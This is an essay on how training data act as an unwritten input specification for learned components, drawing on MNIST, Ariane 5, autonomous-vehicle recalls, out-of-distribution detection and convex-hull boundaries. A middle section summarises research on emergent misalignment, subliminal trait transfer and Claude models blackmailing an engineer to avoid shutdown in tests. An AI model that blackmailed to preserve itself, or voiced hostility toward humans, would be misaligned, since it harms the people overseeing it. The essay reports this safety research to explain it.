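# Training data as the unwritten input specification of a learned component

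## What does it mean to call training data an input specification?

A learned component is a part of a larger system that engineers trained on data instead of programming with explicit rules. Spam filters, speech recognisers and the vision software in cars all contain such parts. An input specification states which inputs a piece of software handles correctly. Ordinary software often comes with one, in its manual or in the code, but a learned component usually doesn't. Anyone who wants to know which inputs the component handles correctly has little to go on besides its training examples. This is why the training data can be called an input specification, though nobody wrote them as one.

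### Preconditions and contracts

A square-root routine takes a number and returns its square root. Its type states the format of what goes in and what comes out, here one real number each way. But −4 is a real number too, and it has no real square root, so the type lets in inputs that the routine cannot handle. Programmers close the gap with a precondition, a condition that an input must meet before the routine promises a correct result. Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract*, a short set of notes on the programming language Eiffel, gives the routine with a line that requires x >= 0 before the body and a line after it that ensures Result*Result = x. The second line is a postcondition, the promise about the output. (Computers round, so a working version would have to allow a small tolerance.)

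A precondition and a postcondition together make a contract. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explained the term with a Paris courier service. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs; the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is heavier, the courier has no obligation to deliver it. In software, a call that breaks the precondition is a bug in the calling program, and a wrong result after a valid call is a bug in the routine. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, the caller doesn't have to meet any requirement that the contract leaves out. A routine with no stated precondition therefore has the weakest one possible, "Require True", which every input satisfies.

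### A digit recogniser

A program that reads handwritten digits takes a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and returns one of the ten digits. The format allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different grids, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. MNIST, the standard collection for training such programs, has 60,000 training images. Nearly all of the possible grids look like television static, and the program returns a digit for those too. Nothing in the program identifies the grids for which that digit is meaningful. By Meyer's rule the recogniser has the precondition True, but nobody who built one would guarantee its output for every grid, so its contract has conditions that aren't written down.

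The history of the images reveals some of them. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the MNIST digits back to their writers, who were US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups so that the training and test images would resemble each other. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in the larger grid by its centre of gravity. Their exact procedure was lost, so Yadav and Bottou reconstructed it by repeatedly comparing their results with the originals. They found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred images do substantially worse on the standard test images. Presumably networks trained on MNIST also do worse on correctly centred images, in which case the half-pixel offset had been an unwritten input condition of MNIST-trained programs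 for twenty-five years.

Brightness is a cruder example. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained LeNet-5, a small, older network, on MNIST. It classified 99.21% of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 34.65% of the same digits with light and dark reversed. In MNIST, the ink has high pixel values and the paper is near zero. A photograph of dark ink on white paper reverses this, so a caller could break the condition with an ordinary image. When the researchers added shifted and mirrored copies to the training set, accuracy rose slightly to 99.25% on ordinary digits but fell to 12.38% on reversed ones, little better than guessing. Ten human volunteers who sorted traffic signs lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on negatives. These are old results from small networks, and they don't show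 what a current vision model can do. But the input format allowed both kinds of image, and accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reveal the failure on negatives.

### The same-distribution assumption

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. In training, a program repeatedly feeds it an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The developers then calculate a test score by measuring the error on examples they held back from training.

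The theory behind this assumes a probability distribution P that produces pairs of an image x and its correct digit y. The quantity of interest is the expected error of a trained program f, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the average is over pairs drawn from P. R(f) can't be computed because P is unknown, but the share of mistakes on independent test examples from P approximates it. For an error near 1% on 10,000 images, Yadav and Bottou give a 95% margin of plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. Applying the test score to the program in use relies on the same-distribution assumption, which is that the inputs in use also come from P.

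The assumption that inputs come from the training distribution, P, is the closest thing a learned component has to a precondition by default. The number −4 violates an ordinary precondition such as x >= 0 by itself, but a single image usually can't violate this assumption, because P describes how often inputs occur and one image has no frequency.

Statisticians distinguish a distribution from its support, which is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. Two sources can share a support and differ in distribution. Half of the standard MNIST test images come from 48 Census employees, whose clean handwriting contributes little to the total error. If nearly all the mistakes fall in the other half, which students wrote, an office that receives only student handwriting will see almost double the published error rate, even though every kind of image it receives was in the training data. A specification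 that names only the support therefore lets a caller check each input, but it can't justify an error rate. Naming the distribution can justify one, but the caller can then check only whole batches of inputs against the specification. A contract in the courier's sense provides both a check on each input and a justified error rate.

### Three regions

We can keep these matters apart by imagining a large sheet of paper on which each point is one possible grid of grey values. The sheet has three partly overlapping outlines on it.

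- The data region is the part of the sheet that the training data came from, in other words the support.
- The reliable region holds the inputs on which the component's error stays below a stated limit.
- The intended region holds the inputs that the system's designers want the component to handle in use.

Suppose a bank uses a digit recogniser trained on MNIST to read cheques. The recogniser is either right or wrong about any one image, so a limit on its error rate has to apply to a kind of input, such as sevens with a crossbar. The reliable region consists of the kinds of input on which the recogniser stays within that limit, so it is larger for a limit of 5% than for a limit of 0.1%.

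| Where an input lies | What it might be |
|---|---|
| In all three regions | A tidy 7, scaled and centred by the MNIST recipe |
| Intended and reliable, outside the data region | A digit in a thicker pen than any MNIST writer used, which the program still reads |
| Intended, outside the other two | A digit in dark ink on bright paper, with the brightness left as photographed |
| In the data region, outside the reliable region | A scrawl like those of some students, which the program keeps taking for a 9 |

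Calling training data an input specification means claiming that the data region can be used in place of the reliable region. The specification is useful only if the data region also covers the intended region. Neither condition follows from the definitions of these regions.

### Data that encode requirements

The claim belongs to safety engineering, where certifiers ask for evidence linking requirements to the finished product, and a trained model leaves a gap in that evidence. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) fill the gap with the data, which "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". They repeat the sentence in *Sufficiency of training data*, practical guidance from the University of York. Each labelled example is a very small requirement (for this grid of pixels, return 7), and sixty thousand of them replace a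 written description of what a seven looks like.

The same guidance, though, sets four requirements for a data set that weaken the idea that the data could be the whole specification. The data should be relevant to the intended use, so pictures of German road signs are unsuitable for a car on British roads. They should be complete, with suitable combinations of features, so that a kind of animal does not always appear against the same background. They should also be balanced between classes, and accurate in their measurements and labels. One can count the examples in each class from the data alone, but to judge the German signs irrelevant, one must already know that the car is for Britain, which the photographs do not show. Accordingly, the guidance treats the model's requirements as an input to data collection and the data sets as its output. The data encode requirements that somebody already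 had, and recovering those requirements from the data is a separate task.

The four input spaces that Ashmore and colleagues distinguish show how much is missing. The input domain is everything the software accepts, for instance all grids of 256 by 256 eight-bit values. Within it lies the operational domain, the inputs to expect in the intended use, which comes close to the intended region. (Vehicle engineers call such a domain an operational design domain and describe it by named conditions like weather and speed.) The third space is the failure domain, the inputs that arise from failures elsewhere in the system, and the fourth is the inputs that an attacker makes. A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain and a crack in the lens to the failure domain. Somebody has to draw that line, because it can't be read off a folder of images. Ashmore and colleagues expected the operational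 domain to be a thin, lower-dimensional sheet inside the input domain, and they listed measuring completeness over it as an open challenge.

Training data also tend to lack examples of inputs the component should reject. The 60,000 MNIST training images, for example, are all digits. Ashmore and colleagues mention a remedy, an artificial "dustbin" class with suitably placed samples, but developers must then decide which inputs belong in that class, which amounts to writing a specification.

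Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, expressed the difficulty in the notation of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. M ⊨ P means that a program M satisfies a property P (P no longer stands for the distribution, as it did in the last few paragraphs). When the program's environment matters, one specifies it as E and writes E, M ⊨ P. For a learned model, Wing proposed D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data, including data that nobody has seen yet. A proof then needs a description of the unseen data. If the data follow a normal distribution, a mean and a variance are enough. Wing asked what to do with large real-world data sets that fit no common statistical model, and gave no answer. Proving the property for every possible distribution would not help either, since a model is only meant for some of them.

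The proof may also be circular. Its assumptions about unseen data may well be the ones used to build the model, in which case it inherits any errors in them. Wing suggested either checking the description of D separately with statistical tools or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it step by step. Either might work, but both start from a description that somebody wrote. Wing's remark about dented cars also suggests that the pictures alone don't determine the right answer. Given the same picture of a dented car, a traffic recogniser should ignore the dent, but a quality-control recogniser in a car factory should not.

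Researchers have since written contracts for systems with learned parts. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying such systems, defines a contract as a pair of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run satisfies the contract when A implies G, so a run that breaks the assumption also satisfies it. The result is a probability over a distribution of runs, so we still have to ask where that distribution comes from. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (2026) attaches contracts to the functions of machine-learning libraries. Some of these restrict the range of a feature, and others test whether training and test data have similar enough distributions. These conditions all concern named quantities, such as speeds, positions and feature values, but the quantities that matter in a grid of 784 grey values have no names.

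### Ordinary code and the loss of Ariane 5

Conventional routines do not always state the range of inputs they can handle. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 launcher broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into an integer format too small for it. The value had always stayed within bounds on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion failed, and the processor shut down, as specified. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had stopped a twentieth of a second earlier.

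Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a "reuse specification error". The limit was recorded in an obscure part of a document but not in the code, and they thought that a one-line precondition, horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias, would probably have prevented the crash. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, was not persuaded. As printed, the precondition would accept any negative value, and it applies to an integer, whereas the failure occurred in converting a floating-point number to an integer. The more serious objection is that a reviewer would have had nothing to compare the precondition with, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. Garlington seems right about this, since a stated range helps only someone who also knows what inputs to expect. The Inquiry Board asked for both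 trajectory data in the specifications and a declaration of each device's limitations, which it thought "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device".

Unwritten ranges are therefore not unique to machine learning. But unlike the range of a learned component, the Ariane limit is one an engineer can in principle read from the code, because the conversion produces a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The developers had checked every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80%.

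A trained digit recogniser has no line of code that rejects unsuitable input. It multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and these steps run without error on any grid, whether it shows a seven or static. Reading the arithmetic more closely would not show which inputs it handles correctly, because that depends on what the writer meant, which the program does not record. We can check a square root by squaring it, but nobody has a formula for whether an image shows a seven, and there would be no reason to train a network if somebody did.

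Engineers who assemble a system from components that others made, as the Ariane 5 engineers did, most need the missing specification. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI would take the form of many services, each calling narrower ones through defined interfaces. He gave a translation service the type string → string, which accepts any text as input.

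## Does the valid range end where the training data end?

A learned component can fail on inputs that resemble its training data and succeed on inputs that don't. A caller of Drexler's translation service who has no stated limits therefore can't safely decide when to rely on it by checking whether an input resembles the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It got 32% of the test photographs wrong, although they came from the same collection as the training photographs. Conversely, image classifiers are right about most test images even though nearly all of these lie outside the convex hull of the training set (the images one can make by blending training images), and language models have proved theorems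 that nobody had proved before.

### Why a network answers anyway

A digit recogniser computes ten scores, one for each digit. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by computing exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r) for each digit k, where f_k is the score of that digit. Developers treat the largest share as the program's confidence in its answer. Because the ten shares always add up to 1, nothing is left over for "this is not a digit". Hein and colleagues proved that a very common type of network gives one class a large share on inputs far from its training data, rather than giving every class about 10%, so a caller cannot rely on low confidence to identify and discard these inputs.

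Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero, so it is either off or passes its sum on unchanged. As long as no unit switches, every score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on-off patterns, and each pattern holds on one convex piece of the input space.

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't re-enter a convex piece it has left, and there are only finitely many pieces, so the input eventually stays in one of them. In that piece the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, with fixed weights v_k and a fixed constant a_k, so the gap between the best score and the next one grows linearly with α. Softmax exponentiates this gap. With two classes and a gap equal to α, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−α), which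 is 73% for α = 1, 99.3% for α = 5 and 99.995% for α = 10. For almost every starting input, the confidence tends to 100% as α grows, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last piece, and trained networks hardly ever have such classes. If all the scores are divided by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, the same confidence is still reached at a larger α.

Some classifiers do lose confidence far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps shrink towards zero with distance, so all the scores approach zero far from the data, and the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and they described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as an important open problem.

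Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. The researchers therefore tested a network trained on MNIST. They multiplied images of random noise until the network reported 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of only 1.5, and then moved the values back into the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the resulting images, any of which a caller could submit. Its average confidence was 46% on smoothed noise without this scaling, 65% on pictures of clothing, and 82% on a set that extends MNIST to handwritten letters, compared with 99% on digits. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of digits would also accept 12% of the clothing and 37% of the letters.

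As a remedy, Hein and colleagues used noise to represent everything outside the data. They made half of the training images noise and trained the network to give every class equal probability on those images. In the stronger version, a search first altered each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible. On noise altered in this way, average confidence fell from 100% to 16%, while the error on ordinary digits rose only from 0.51% to 0.66%. But 31% of the letters still got past the threshold. The method also barely helped a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, to reject CIFAR-100's photographs of other things. The share that got past the threshold fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%.

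*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score outgrows the others far from the data. It proves that confidence in the original classes then can't become arbitrarily high, which solves the problem raised by the theorem. But the guarantee applies only far from the data, so it may not cover a handwritten letter q, which isn't very far from a 9.

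### Failures on the road

A deployed system contains more than one network, and its engineers can add separate checks. Tesla's driver-assistance software FSD relies on cameras alone, so Tesla added a program to detect when they can't see properly. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reviews nine crashes, one of them fatal. The system either failed to detect conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. By Tesla's own analysis, an updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not yet established a defect, and on 2 July it was still requesting data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

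*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator NHTSA, explains a failure in its driverless taxis. The cars stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. They also avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. In a software release of August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a stopped bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions before it had corrected all 3,067 cars.

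The design lacked a rule that keeping out of the way must never take priority over waiting for a bus with its lights on. Training on more pictures of school buses might not have helped, since the cars had already recognised the buses and stopped for them. The streets hadn't changed, but an update to one part of the system had shrunk the range of situations that the whole system handled correctly, so a statement of that range written in July would have been wrong by September.

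A flood in April 2026 also shows that recognising a hazard isn't enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Later that day Waymo in effect added a precondition, narrowing the approved scope of operation for its cars to exclude conditions in which they were more likely to meet flooding on fast roads.

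Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo cars entered them at least 13 times in April and May, and that the company then updated the software to recognise the zones better. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, and Waymo took its cars off freeways. None of the three filings establishes that training data were at fault, and all three leave the section for the cause blank. But in both 2026 cases Waymo could keep its cars out of the dangerous conditions sooner than it could make them handle those conditions.

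### Many programs fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described an obstacle to fixing such failures by collecting more of the right examples. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many programs that do equally well on held-out test data but differ in other ways that matter. The data then don't determine which of those programs the developers get.

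One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. At the start, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the counts from the first weeks determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, the rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.6 and D = 2.5 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and only 6% in the second.

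A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, while this model has two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same set of about a million labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. On ordinary test images the copies got about 76% right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images the average fell to about 20%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary test score did not predict which copies would do better on pixelated images. The team found a similar pattern in programs that detect diabetic eye disease when they used pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

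Later work was more encouraging about test scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared a wide range of models on several kinds of changed data, including newly collected photographs and satellite images. Models with higher accuracy on the ordinary test usually had higher accuracy on the changed data too. The relationship was nearly a straight line, though it was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue images from other hospitals. This is compatible with the result of D'Amour and colleagues, because they compared models with practically the same test scores, which left no differences in score to predict from, while Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different scores. The ordinary test can therefore help a buyer choose between a poor model and a good one, but a developer who retrains a good model with a new seed can't rely on it to show that behaviour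 on unusual inputs has stayed the same.

### Effects far from the subject of the data

Developers of language models usually start with a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller data set. Someone might predict the smaller set's effect from its subject, assuming that a set of programming exercises affects programming.

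Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The broad change did not appear in a control experiment where the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was of the same kind in both experiments, so it can't explain the difference. The model seems to have generalised from what it means to give someone insecure code they didn't ask for.

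The effect, called emergent misalignment, is also uneven, with some questions drawing many more bad answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activations on each evaluation question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted these activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the evaluation questions, which would explain how a narrow data set can have broad effects. Together, these results mean that a reader would need the original model as well as the data set to foresee such effects.

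In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher language model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. In one experiment, the share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to about 60%, although someone reading every number in the training set would have found nothing about owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example with cats, in which a student went beyond naming the animal and produced replies like "Purrfect!" The transfer generally required the teacher and student to come from the same original model.

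Cloud and colleagues obtained a similar result with handwritten digits. They trained a small network on MNIST after giving it extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network, which started from the same random weights, then learned to reproduce only those extra outputs, and only on images of noise. It classified more than half of the real MNIST digits correctly, though its training set contained no digits or labels. The second network had therefore gained some skill outside the region its training data covered.

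Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged. LoRA can't explain the digit experiment, which did not use it. If the paper is right about language models, the outcome depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on the data and the original model, so the data alone are an even poorer guide to the outcome.

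The effects of training can also spread in a direction that developers want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault in Claude, Anthropic's language model. For instance, in fictional test scenarios where an AI agent was about to be shut down, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. The researchers attribute this fault largely to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools.

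To fill the gap, the team generated about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the test scenarios, in all of which the assistant declined to do the harmful thing, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour over three kinds of scenario fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data of this kind, some 85 million tokens (word fragments), it fell to about 1%. The team then tried transcripts much less similar to the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI has nothing at stake and no tools to misuse. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on the 85 million.

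| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

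Like the 50 image classifiers, the two models in the last two rows had the same test score but behaved differently elsewhere. The model trained on advice scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can therefore stop a problem from showing up in the test without removing much of it.

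Even describing the advice data as "advice on ethical dilemmas" would leave out what made them work. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When the data covered the same kind of dilemmas but the replies were not rewritten, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The researchers offer hypotheses about the reasons but no full explanation, and they ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models. Still, the results are evidence against inferring a fine-tuned model's range from a list of the topics in its data.

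### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

If the training data can't mark the limits of reliability in advance, a developer can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input or answer during use and discards the doubtful ones. Many researchers have built monitors that look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target, because a monitor exists to stop wrong answers and developers should judge it by how many it stops.

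An invented example shows how much detecting unfamiliar inputs can differ from detecting errors. Suppose a bank's digit recogniser reads 10,000 digits. Of these, 9,000 look like its training data, and it misreads 1% of them, or 90. The other 1,000 are written with a thicker pen than any in the training data, and it misreads 5% of them, or 50. A monitor that detects unfamiliar digits perfectly would get a perfect score on the usual measure of out-of-distribution detection. It would reject all 1,000 thick-pen digits, including 950 that the recogniser read correctly, and let through the 90 errors on familiar digits, which are about 64% of all errors.

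Guérin and colleagues call their alternative out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. In experiments on popular image data sets, they found that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that these scores didn't show which monitor was best at catching errors. Scope depends on the particular trained model, so two of D'Amour's 50 classifiers have different scopes even though the same inputs are unfamiliar to both. A monitor that uses only the training data can't distinguish between the two classifiers.

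Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful. If someone feeds the recogniser a letter, any digit it returns is wrong, so detecting the unfamiliar input also detects the error. Counting wrong answers requires someone to know the right ones. The bank can measure the 5% error rate for thick pens only after a clerk has labelled a sample of thick-pen digits. Until then, it has no estimate, and rejecting those digits may be sensible. A good record on errors already labelled doesn't guarantee much about a kind of input that nobody has thought of, such as the first cheque written in white ink on black paper.

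### What data can supply

A data set can supply the parts of a specification that describe past observations. It shows which values and combinations occurred and how often. Its labelled examples can serve as tests, and held-out examples give an error rate that applies if new inputs come from the same distribution. For a component with a narrow and stable job, this may be most of what a caller needs.

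People have to write down the error rate the bank will accept and the decision to refuse letters instead of reading them as digits, because the data can't supply either. The data also can't show how the component behaves on inputs unlike those in the set, since that depends on the seed, the original model and the training method as well. Developers have to find this out by testing the finished program, and they have to test again after an update, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed.

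## Can a boundary be drawn around high-dimensional data?

A data set describes the inputs that developers collected, but a caller has to decide whether to use the component on a new one. For that, the caller needs an envelope (a written statement of the inputs for which the developers claim a certain performance) and a membership test (a procedure for deciding whether an input lies inside the envelope). The test can reject an input that belongs inside the envelope, which is a false exclusion, or accept one that belongs outside, which is a false admission.

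The obvious plan is to draw the envelope around the data region. If every input consisted of two numbers, an engineer could plot the training examples and draw a line around them by eye. This is impossible with 784 grey values, so a rule has to define the boundary.

### A range for each variable

The crudest way to draw a boundary is to record the lowest and highest value of each variable in the training data and accept an input if all its values lie within these ranges. With two variables the accepted region is a rectangle, and with more it is a box.

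A box that bounds each pixel by its lowest and highest training values wrongly excludes few new digits. Suppose a new digit comes from the same source as N training digits, and all N + 1 are sorted by the brightness of one pixel. The new digit is equally likely to land in any place, so the chance that it comes first or last, and so falls outside the training range, is 2/(N + 1). Ties, which are common in images, only lower this chance. With 60,000 training digits and 784 pixels, the chance that at least one pixel falls outside its range is at most 784 × 2/60,001, or 2.6%.

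The box also catches some unsuitable inputs. The corner pixels are zero in every MNIST training image, so the box rejects a photograph of dark ink on bright paper. But it checks each pixel separately, and pixels near the middle range from 0 to 255 in the training set. It therefore accepts an image with static in the middle and a blank margin. The empty share of a box grows quickly with the number of variables. If the data fill a ball, the ball takes up 79% of the smallest box around it in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and about two parts in 10¹⁴ in thirty.

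### The convex hull

A tighter boundary is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training examples. In two dimensions, its edge has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A program can test whether an input is outside the hull by looking for a flat surface that separates it from all the training examples.

The convex hull of the training data includes some inputs it shouldn't, but its false exclusions are far worse. An equal blend of two training images, a 3 and a 7, is inside by definition, though it looks like a double exposure. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of the corresponding training images. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images are on average 4,838 units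 apart.

Raw pixels may be the wrong representation to test, since a trained network converts them into features that better distinguish classes. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun therefore also tested features in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). Their network, pretrained on ImageNet's roughly one million labelled photographs, turns each image into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and measured what share of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% in 10 dimensions, 26% in 20 and 1% in 30.

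To explain this, they cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and inside if N is above. This threshold is about 1,100 points for d = 30 and about 10¹³ for d = 100. The theorem describes the limit as d grows, so it guarantees nothing exact at d = 30. Even so, ImageNet's million training images are about 900 times the threshold for 30 dimensions, so by this formula nearly all the test images should be inside the hull, but only 1% were.

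The formula fits badly because Bárány and Füredi's theorem gives only the number of points at which it stops being nearly certain that every point is a corner of the hull. At about that number, a few points fall inside the hull of the others, but nearly all are still corners, and a new point would almost certainly land outside. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) cites a result of Pivovarov's that the hull needs roughly d^(d/2) points to fill most of the ball. That is about 10²² points for d = 30 and 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. A cube takes fewer, about 2.14^d points, but this is still some 8 billion for d = 30. Image features fill neither a ball nor a cube, but a million images is so far below both figures that a share of 1% is unsurprising, and the correction strengthens the case against the hull.

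These results suggest that the hull is the wrong boundary, rather than that image classifiers work far outside their proper range. The best programs read 99.84% of the MNIST test digits correctly, yet a bank that used the hull as its envelope would have rejected every one of those digits. The test digits also come from the same mixture of writers as the training digits, so the hull doesn't even describe where the data came from. Balestriero and colleagues likewise concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will do.

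Mathematicians can prove that some models work outside the range of their training data. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, studied extremely smooth functions that depend less and less on each further variable. They proved that, for suitable networks, the error keeps shrinking as the training data increase, even on inputs that lie beyond the training range by a fixed factor in every variable. In an experiment with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, the error outside the training range also fell with more data, but more slowly than the error inside it. The theorem doesn't cover digit recognisers, because the correct answer jumps from one digit to another instead of changing smoothly.

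Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that Balestriero and colleagues had looked for the hull in the wrong space. If two training examples lie at the ends of a curved wire, their hull is the straight line between them, which misses all the points in the middle of the wire. Those points do lie between the two examples if position is measured along the wire. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 features of small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers to between 2 and 16 numbers. Four or eight were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and with that few, nearly all test images were inside the hull.

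With 16 numbers, about half the test images were inside the hull, so those inside could be compared with those outside. Being inside the hull was generally a poor predictor of whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor, and images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified.

### Balls around the examples

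A boundary can use this distance directly by accepting an input if it lies within some radius r of at least one training example. The accepted region is then a collection of balls that can overlap. It can bend, have holes or consist of separate pieces, and it need not contain the blend of a 3 and a 7.

The difficulty is choosing the radius r. Small balls leave gaps between the training examples, and legitimate inputs fall into these gaps. Large balls close the gaps but extend past the edge of the data region by up to r, so they admit inputs that don't belong. Only more data can reduce both errors together, and the number of balls needed to fill a D-dimensional region grows like (1/r)^D. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^D times as many examples, which is 4 times for D = 2 and about a billion for D = 30.

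Distances between raw pixel values are also a poor guide to whether two images resemble each other. A small blot that makes a 3 unreadable can change fewer pixels than moving the 3 slightly to one side, so a ball around the original image that is large enough to include the shifted 3 may also include the unreadable one. Yousefzadeh similarly notes that changing the background behind a cat in a photograph moves the image a long way in pixel space.

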